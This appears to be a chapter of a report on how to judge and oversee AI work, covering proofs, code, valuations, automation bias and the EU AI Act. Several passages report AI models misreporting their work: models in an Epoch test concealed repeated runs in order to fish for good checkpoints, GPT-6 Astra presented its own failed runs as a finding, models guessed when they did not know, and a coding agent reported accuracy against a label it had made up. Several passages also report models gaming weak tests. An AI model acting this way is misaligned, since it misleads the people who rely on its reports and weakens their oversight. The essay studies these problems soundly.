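Several everyday decisions are the same whether an AI reasons or only seems to. The bookkeeper should still test the program on known duplicates, someone still has to be responsible for it, and an agent still needs limits.

How far to trust a source on new problems depends on how it produces its answers. The Quanta Magazine introduction mentions Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. He tapped out correct answers with a hoof, but he was responding to small movements that people made when he reached the right number. His answers were correct as long as the questioner knew them, so anyone deciding whether to trust him with an unsolved sum would have needed to know how he got his answers.

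The bookkeeper is in a similar position if the firm starts buying from abroad. A system that matched the wording of familiar invoices may fail on a new layout, while one that worked out what makes two invoices the same may still work. The bookkeeper can't tell which kind of system it is from nine good programs for British suppliers, but might find out by testing it on a few foreign invoices.

The process also matters to anyone who relies on an explanation. An investor who only wants a price estimate can compare past estimates with the prices companies later sold for. One who plans to use the report's reasons to argue with the seller needs those reasons to be sound, and should check them against the accounts rather than assume the estimate was based on them.

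Another question is who frames the problem. Richardson and colleagues report that coding agents mostly guess when a request is unclear, and don't flag the guess as a choice. For example, a supplier might send a corrected invoice under the same number as the original, and the firm has to decide whether that counts as a duplicate. The bookkeeper could include such an invoice in the sample files and see whether the system asks how to treat it.

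## Whether a product can be judged without knowing how it was made

Someone who holds the product view can accept that how work is made sometimes matters and still argue that people can check most work when it arrives. But people can check a proof much more fully than a valuation, even when the same model produced both.

### What a proof checker establishes

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorem statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions and a short list of standard axioms. Lean flags any gap the author leaves, and a single command lists all the axioms a proof uses. A reader therefore doesn't need to know whether the proof came from a professor or from thousands of AI agents after days of failed attempts.

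In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that agents found the proof in about 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra took 17 more to write and check a version in Lean. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that the question had been open for roughly 90 years. It gives the proof both in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, so people could confirm that it was right without reading the agents' discarded attempts.

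Lean can't confirm that a theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose someone writing the formal statement asked for a smooth flow that reaches infinite speed, but forgot to require that the fluid have finite energy. This flow would qualify:

*u* = (*x*, *y*, −2*z*) / (1 − *t*)

Here *u* is the velocity at the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) and time *t*. With a suitable choice of pressure it satisfies the equations, and the speed becomes infinite at *t* = 1. But the speed also increases without limit with distance, so the fluid has infinite energy from the start, unlike any real fluid. Lean would accept a correct proof only a few lines long. Only a person who read the statement and knew the problem would notice that the statement doesn't require finite energy.

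The real result also needed careful reading. Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem accepts a proof that a fluid can break down while a smooth outside force pushes it, and OpenAI's theorem includes such a force, as Live Science reported in September 2026. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved, with a great deal of help from AI, that a fluid can break down with no outside force, a result that Terence Tao (2026) discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Both theorems are correct, but anyone who thought the September headlines were about a fluid with no outside force had misread the result, and no proof checker would have caught that mistake.

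The translation into formal language is harder still for Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum version of the theory exists mathematically, which solves half of another Millennium Prize problem. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a complete mathematical definition, so somebody has to decide what "exists" means. The official description of the problem refers to published lists of axioms. A computer can confirm that an object satisfies such a list, but experts have to judge whether the list captures the theory physicists use. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), a committee of five outside experts, accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

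A proof does not show who deserves credit for it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the Navier–Stokes result massive but "not without controversy". Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. According to Willison, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but says he got no answer about training. OpenAI denies having seen the work. A system that had seen the drafts and one that had not could have produced the same Lean file, so only records of the process could settle the dispute.

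### What tests, review and use miss in code

Most programs have no exact statement of what they should do, so people check them piecemeal. A bookkeeper can run an invoice program on cases with known answers, ask someone to read the code, or start using it and see what goes wrong.

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the bookkeeper plants twenty duplicates and the program finds all twenty, it may still miss duplicates from a supplier that changed its name in March. Professional tests have the same weakness. In SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, models try to fix bugs in real open-source software, and each fix is checked with automated tests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that weak tests and leaked solutions inflated success rates on the benchmark severalfold. Given only a bug's description, models also identified the file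 containing it far more often in SWE-bench's projects than in others, which suggests that they had memorised those projects. The estimate dates from 2025, but weak tests can also pass bad fixes from newer models.

A reviewer can find faults that nobody wrote a test for, such as a program that saves suppliers' bank details in a folder the whole office can open, but this is hard when there is a lot of code to read. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with the research group METR, models rebuild real programs from scratch. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for 8 July mentions programs of tens of thousands of lines. In June, Epoch AI described a run in which a model worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 100 hours to read a program of 30,000 lines.

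Someone who wants a copy of an existing program can skip most of the code reading, give both programs the same inputs and compare the outputs. This tests for weak equivalence, which is about all a buyer of a copy needs. On MirrorCode, a benchmark that asks models to reimplement existing programs, the best model had solved 56% of the tasks by July. But firms often commission software because no original exists, so they can't check it this way.

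Ordinary use exposes faults that matter to the user, if somebody notices them. If the program wrongly flags an invoice as a duplicate, the supplier will complain about the late payment. If it misses a duplicate, the firm pays twice and the supplier may well say nothing. So a month without complaints is decent evidence that the program raises few false alarms, but poor evidence that it finds the duplicates.

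A high overall ranking doesn't show that a model is good at every kind of task. GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on GDPx, a benchmark of professional tasks, in late November, yet Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering.

Sometimes a fault isn't visible in the finished work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a language model. The benchmark was a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, the better of the two achieved 15% of that method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques.

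Both models overstated their results. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance, and their transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left its reruns out.

Suppose a method has no effect and luck alone moves the score from run to run, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, a single run will show no gain, but the best of ten will show a gain of about 1.5 points. A reader of the write-up can't distinguish that gain from a real improvement. To tell them apart, someone has to read the transcripts or repeat the experiment with fresh runs. Repeating it judges the product on its own, as the product view requires, but takes much more GPU time than reading the transcripts.

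### A valuation with correct arithmetic

Consider a company larger than the furniture maker, one that should bring in £10 million of cash next year. A common method values a company as the sum of all its future cash, with later years counting for less. If *C* is next year's cash, *g* its yearly growth and *r* the discount rate, meaning the yearly return the buyer requires, then

*V* = *C*/(1 + *r*) + *C*(1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + *C*(1 + *g*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *C*/(*r* − *g*)

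as long as *g* is smaller than *r*. With a discount rate of 9% and growth of 3%, the company is worth 10/(0.09 − 0.03), or £167 million. With growth of 4%, it is worth £200 million. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and one percentage point of assumed growth has added a fifth to the price.

| Assumed growth | Value (£ million) | Share of value from cash more than ten years away |
|---|---|---|
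| 2% | 143 | 51% |
| 3% | 167 | 57% |
| 4% | 200 | 63% |
| 5% | 250 | 69% |

The buyer has to decide now, but in every row, more than half of the value depends on years they can't observe for a decade.

An investor can still check the assumptions as well as the arithmetic. The £10 million should match the company's accounts and order book. The growth rate can't stay above that of the whole economy for ever, since the company would end up larger than the economy. The investor can also rearrange the formula as *g* = *r* − *C*/*V* and see that a seller who asks for £200 million is in effect predicting 4% growth for ever.

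None of this shows whether 3% or 4% is right. It would help to know where the report's figure came from, because a rate from the seller's brochure deserves less weight than one from twenty years of industry data. A good report would state its source so the investor could look it up. Judging a valuation, unlike judging a proof, therefore requires knowing at least a little about how the system made it.

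There is still little evidence on how well AI does financial work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report that the best model scored 12% when they launched the benchmark in early November. That score covers chip design and biology as well as finance, so it is only a rough guide to how well AI does valuations.

Another benchmark, APEX-Agents, contains tasks that professionals wrote to resemble the work of investment-banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* explains that the model gets a prompt and a set of files, many of them irrelevant, and that graders mark its work using a rubric. Graders can give a mark for stating a growth rate and defending it, but not for the rate being right, because nobody knows that yet. A model could therefore get full marks for doing what a careful analyst does and still misjudge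 growth, as careful analysts sometimes do.

### How good the finished work is

Graders can judge work without knowing how it was made if they have a professional's version to compare it with. The Remote Labor Index makes this comparison for 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators rated Fable 5's work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the figure at 16.1%, up from 2.5% eight months before. Clients usually have to judge the work without this comparison, because they wouldn't hire anyone if they already had a professional's version.

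Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks, using its own standards for employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They regard 65% as a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix what is wrong. The models did better at well-defined jobs such as coding than at those that required judgement. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong found that the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the employee standard in November.

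One of the October errors would have been hard to see in the finished article. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had no particular reason to doubt it, but someone who checked the settings could have found the cause quickly.

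### Relying on an instrument and trusting a speaker

People rely on a thermometer because it has worked before and they know roughly how it works. They believe a doctor partly for similar reasons, but also because the doctor vouches for the diagnosis. The philosopher Annette Baier pointed out that someone people trust can betray them, whereas something they merely rely on can only disappoint them. The philosopher Richard Moran argued that speakers take responsibility for the truth of what they tell people, which gives listeners a kind of reason to believe it that no instrument reading provides.

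An AI system's output looks like a statement that someone vouches for. The system can write "Growth should settle at about 4%", as an analyst might, but it has no reputation to lose. Unless the developer or the person who signs the report takes responsibility for that sentence, an investor has no one to trust and should treat it as a reading from an instrument. To use the reading sensibly, the investor needs to know what range the instrument covers and how often it is wrong within that range.

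*Humanity's First Exam* (Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail at questions most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on every try. When only one of several tries had to be right, they reached 100%, so they could answer the questions but did not do so consistently.

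The test overstates how often models get ordinary questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already answered incorrectly. But small error rates accumulate over many steps. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, independently of the others, will complete a twenty-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time. Margondai and colleagues raise a similar point about a popular measure of progress, the length of task that AI completes half the time. One analysis found that tasks AI completes 80% of the time are only about a quarter as long.

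The errors also cluster in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models longer to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. The bookkeeper should therefore check scanned invoices more carefully than ones that arrive as text.

A thermometer taken outside its range often shows an error or sticks at its highest mark. A language model asked a question it can't answer correctly can produce a guess worded just like a correct answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess at such factual questions instead of declining to answer. It reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

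These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, so its overall error rate is lower. If a model knew 80% of the answers and guessed on 59% of the rest, about 12% of its responses would be wrong guesses. If it guessed on only 4% of the rest, fewer than 1% would be. The investor might reasonably prefer a model that knew slightly less but left blanks instead of guessing. Mollick thinks the weaknesses of the newest models are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. That may be true of Fable 5.2, which Mollick was testing, but the differences in guessing suggest it isn't true of every leading model.

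Within a day, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement went from a claim people had to take on trust to a proof they could check. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted OpenAI's press call with the machine-checkable proofs its rivals had published. Anyone who had only the call had to trust a company with an interest in being believed. OpenAI's own page of the same date links to its Lean files, and anyone who ran them no longer had to trust the company about the mathematics, though they still had only its word about where the ideas came from.

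### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

The way developers train models helps explain guessing and attempts to score well by luck. Outcome supervision bases a model's reward only on its final result, while process supervision bases it on the steps that lead there.

Suppose a training exercise gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while answering "I don't know" scores zero. Margondai and colleagues cite research that finds this pattern in common methods of training and evaluation. A developer can remove the incentive to guess by deducting *k* points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the average score only if the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a one-point deduction and 75% for a three-point deduction.

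Rewarding a program's steps can improve its reasoning as well as its answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that rewarding only results produced about as many right answers as rewarding steps and needed less human labelling, but left more faulty reasoning behind the right answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one program to score solutions by their results and another to score them step by step, then used each to pick the best of many attempts at hard school mathematics problems. The picks were right 72% of the time with scoring by results and 78% with scoring by steps.

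Both experiments used models far weaker than today's, and in the second, people had to label about 800,000 steps. The method also depends on how well graders can tell a good step from one that only looks good, since a model can learn to write whatever graders like.

For computer-checked proofs, the two approaches are nearly the same. The finished proof contains every step that its correctness depends on, so a developer who rewards proofs that pass the checker is rewarding sound steps. The overlap is smaller for code, because rewarding a model for passing tests encourages it to pass them, which it can sometimes do without satisfying the user. Valuations are harder still, because a developer who wanted to reward accurate growth forecasts would have to wait years for the results. Asking graders which report they prefer is much quicker, but as with Drexler's advisers, it could reward a persuasive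 growth forecast of 4% over a well-founded one of 3%.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time and money, so people need some way to decide when to do it. A check pays on average if

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the work contains a serious error, *L* the loss if nobody finds it, *d* the chance that the check catches it and *c* the cost of checking.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the investor's report contains an error that would cost £200,000, and a specialist charges £3,000 to check it. Without a check, the expected loss is £10,000. A specialist who catches 80% of such errors saves £8,000 on average, which leaves the investor £5,000 better off after the fee. One who catches 20% saves only £2,000, which is less than the fee. The specialist has to catch at least 30% of such errors to cover the fee.

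The investor could estimate *d* by planting a few errors in an old report and counting how many the specialist finds, though *d* is likely to be lower for harder work. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave students and staff at a German university four mathematical problems and let them use ChatGPT. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on a simple percentage to 47.8% on the most complex problem, finding the best plan under several constraints. On that problem, participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 points. The final round had only 23 participants and no comparison group, so the study can't show that ChatGPT caused the overconfidence. But people who can't tell that an answer is wrong will check it poorly, whether or not they use AI.

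The chance of error is also hard to estimate. The bookkeeper has had nine good programs from the coding tool, but a tool that got 28% of its programs wrong would still produce nine good ones in a row about one time in twenty. With the investor's figures, the better specialist stops being worth the fee once the chance of error drops below 1.9%. To be reasonably sure from a clean record alone that it is that low, a firm would need about 160 consecutive jobs that had been checked and found sound. Few small firms have such a record, and it becomes less relevant when the model is updated. It can therefore be worth checking a few jobs at random, even when the formula gives a check as not worthwhile, because the firm can use the results to estimate *p*.

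The formula also uses only averages, so a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost £200,000 should check more than the formula implies. If the loss would fall on someone else, such as a supplier whose payment goes to a thief, the firm will check too little unless it counts that loss as its own.

The calculation works better for parts of a job than for the whole. Lean catches errors of logic in a finished formal proof with very little effort, so mathematicians can spend their time checking whether the statement is the right one. A spreadsheet already does the sums in a valuation, so the investor would do better to spend the £3,000 on someone who knows the industry and can question the 4% than on an accountant who adds up the columns again.

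## How well people oversee AI's work

Whether the investor should pay a specialist to check a valuation depends on how many serious errors the specialist would catch. Research in control rooms, hospitals and offices suggests that reviewers often miss errors, especially when the machine they are checking is usually right.

### The jobs that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how computers were changing the work of industrial plant operators. Designers tended to think of operators as unreliable, so they automated as much as they could. Operators were left with the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they also had to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed.

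People are bad at that kind of monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can alert them instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers often tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

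Operators who only watch also find it hard to take over, because they get no practice. Their manual timing gets worse, and they recall what they know about the process more slowly when they seldom use it. Yet they take over only when something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skill.

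Firms usually install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than their staff do, then ask the staff to confirm that those decisions are right. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The staff can't repeat the computer's reasoning fast enough to check it, so they can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable.

Some of AI's products are easier to oversee than this suggests. The investor can take a week to check a valuation, and the bookkeeper can test a program on known duplicates without following its code. An agent that pays suppliers overnight is much more like the automated plants Bainbridge described. In both cases, reviewers need to know the subject well enough to recognise a bad answer, and they used to learn it by doing the work.

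Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators would rarely intervene. The owner of the small firm could follow this advice by having someone prepare one payment batch a month by hand.

Programmers are now going through a similar change. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) takes its figures from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. The filing also reports that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing code line by line.

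If one of them contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, the same engineer would now contribute 4,500, which would take 15 hours to read at 300 lines an hour. Nobody can read that much every day, so much of the code must be checked only by tests, automated review or a quick look. These figures don't show how many faults the reviewers catch. Many of the reviewers learned their trade by writing code, as Bainbridge's first operators learned theirs by running plants.

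### When a person and an AI work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well the two did it together. MIT Sloan (2024) describes the work as the first large meta-analysis of the question. The experiments tested different things on different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for the number of participants, it is

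*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

If people working alone average 60 marks with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 66.4, then *g* is 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it.

In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

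| | 2024 review | October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| AI tested | Mostly older systems | Generative AI only |
| Evidence | 370 effects from 106 experiments | 1,955 effects from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effects) |

Both reviews found that AI helped people, but that on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Judging only by the scores in those experiments, an organisation would have done better to use only the stronger partner.

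The 2024 averages conceal a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both partners, with an effect of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with an effect of −0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
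| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time on the birds and 88% on the hotel reviews. The people who knew birds got most of that gain, but the people judging hotel reviews would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

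This weakens the case for human approval as a general safeguard. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as the owner does when releasing a batch of payments. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. But an average score gives every mistake the same weight. An owner who wrongly delays four payments but stops one to a thief lowers the system's accuracy, yet may save the firm a lot of money.

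The results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages poorly predict what will happen in any particular office. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments in the 2024 review predate today's leading language models, and that many used simple programs that only sorted things into categories. The 2026 review includes newer systems, but it covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it can't show how people work with the models released this autumn.

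The 2026 review is also an example of people overseeing AI. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and had an agent built on a different family of models check more. They call their audit a sanity check, which seems right, because if 5% of the agents' decisions were wrong, a random sample of 30 would still contain no errors about one time in five.

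Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a job. They also found better results with explanations, although these had made no significant difference in 2024. Neither finding establishes a cause, because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. Still, it would make sense for the investor to settle the growth rate and let the system do the sums, rather than choose between two complete valuations.

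### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It is a more specific problem than being bad at the task, which may also be true of people working with a better partner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The review's clearest measurement of the bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on mammograms (breast X-rays).

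Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
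| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the researchers had invented the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans would probably not stay in use for long. The table also compares good advice with bad advice, so part of each drop may come from losing helpful advice rather than from following harmful advice.

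In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans from 20 cases, reading each scan both with and without AI. Among scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the experiment can't establish that experts are immune to the AI's errors, but it does suggest that knowledge protects people better in some tasks than in others.

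People who change an answer after seeing AI output may be correcting an oversight rather than showing bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that some trainee radiologists changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, which is its intended use. When trainees changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, so they may have become surer without seeing anything new.

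Warnings may not stop people from relying too much on AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

### Reviewing what an agent has done

Reviewing an agent's work takes longer than accepting or rejecting a rating, because the agent may have taken dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, on an agent that uses a web browser. The participants in the first study all worked at a large technology company and already knew about such agents. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could read every step the agent took, correct its plan and take over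 the browser, yet ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer.

The researchers then tested different ways of presenting the agent's work. People found the fewest errors when they saw the process as a flowchart. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. This complicates the case for inspecting the process as well as the product, since a summary of sensible steps can hide a step that went wrong.

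In the last study, the researchers built a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved (*g* = 0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). With twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is a concern because people who feel surer after a quicker review will probably review less next time.

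Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals take a test that a software company had used to hire data scientists. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using a coding agent. The data did not record who had left, as participants were told in the instructions. Without guidance, the agent would make up a substitute label, for example by marking people as likely to leave if they worked long hours and had few meetings. It would then predict that label from the same hours and meetings and report an accuracy of about 90% or more, which does not measure how well the model predicts who will actually leave.

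Eleven of the 20 participants handed in work with this fault. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce an invalid result. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, and many of them ran out of time. A manager who judged the work only by its completeness would have preferred some of the worst work. With 20 participants, the study can suggest explanations but not settle them. The half-hour limit also made participants choose between finishing the work and understanding it, and a longer deadline might have eased that choice.

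### Whether it helps to call AI a tool

On the product view, people should use and check AI as they would any powerful tool. There is little evidence, though, that people check a system more carefully when they think of it as a tool than when they think of it as a colleague. A direct test would give everyone the same system with the same errors, describe it to some as a tool and to others as a teammate or an agent, and count the errors each group let through. The controlled studies closest to this question measured something else.

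In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some had a self-driving car, and others had the same car with a name, a gender and a human voice. People trusted the car with the human features more and blamed it less for a simulated accident that another driver caused. In a 2023 experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues changed only what they told people about a mental-health chatbot. People who heard that it had caring motives rated it as more trustworthy and effective than those who heard that it had no motives or manipulative ones. So presentation can change trust and blame, but neither experiment measured whether people checked the machine's work.

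The mammogram experiment gives a reason to doubt that calling AI a "tool" does much to prevent over-reliance. The radiologists thought they were using medical software, and they still made errors by following it. Pilots also showed automation bias with cockpit equipment, which nobody thought of as a colleague.

Ratings and interviews show what people want from AI systems, although they can't isolate the effect of how a system is described. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use one agent for five everyday tasks. The students were happy to let it search files. When it emailed a professor, their average trust fell to 3.1 out of 5 and their wish for it to ask first rose to 4.65. Some regretted delegating even when the result was good, because the agent hadn't shown them what it was about to do. Their reactions seemed to depend on whether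 they could undo an action, not on a fixed idea of what the agent was.

In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) compared two Reddit forums. In one, people who ran agents for practical work discussed control as a matter of permissions and limits. In the other, devoted to a social network for AI agents, people were more concerned with identity and whom to believe. The forums' different purposes may explain this contrast, and the posts don't show what people check.

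People who expect little of a system do not always check it more. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 people who used chatbots daily. One, a medical student, got investment advice that contained an invented figure and noticed only after a long exchange. "It isn't supposed to be reliable," he said, and the mistake did not make him more cautious. Many others also kept using AI as before after serious errors because they felt it made them more capable. Ma and colleagues found that people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work.

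A small firm that wants safer payments would do better to make its software show each batch before sending it than to argue about what to call the software.

### What the law expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

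Article 14 does not yet apply. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was late technical standards. Standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. The invoice program and the valuation would probably not count as high-risk, but a tool that reads mammograms normally would.

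Ben Green had already criticised this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also make flawed systems seem more respectable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official if something goes wrong.

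Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case. A private firm has no voters to consult, but it could still test its reviewers with planted errors before relying on them.

The experiments support Green's main point. A radiologist can be fully aware of automation bias and still follow a wrong suggestion, so awareness is a weak legal requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is no clear standard for when oversight counts as effective. Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas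 such as policing. If two reviewers each missed 55% of the machine's errors independently, both would miss about 30% of them. That share would be higher if the same wrong suggestions swayed both reviewers.

But Article 14 also requires a way to stop the system, and that doesn't depend on a reviewer finding a subtle mistake. AISI's staff, for example, could stop the agents in July without first working out what the agents had done.

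### Who answers for work that someone approved

Suppose a business owner asks a bookkeeper to approve new payment software. The bookkeeper can't read code but runs the software on last year's invoices, sees that the totals are right and approves it. Two months later, a thief alters the bank details on an invoice and the software pays the thief.

The firm will normally still have to pay the supplier, with or without the signature. Inside the firm, it would be unfair to blame the bookkeeper for a weakness that only a programmer could have found. Bainbridge described the operator's job as boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility required. The bookkeeper should answer for the totals, which a bookkeeper can check, and the owner for asking the bookkeeper to approve the security of software that the bookkeeper had no means of judging.

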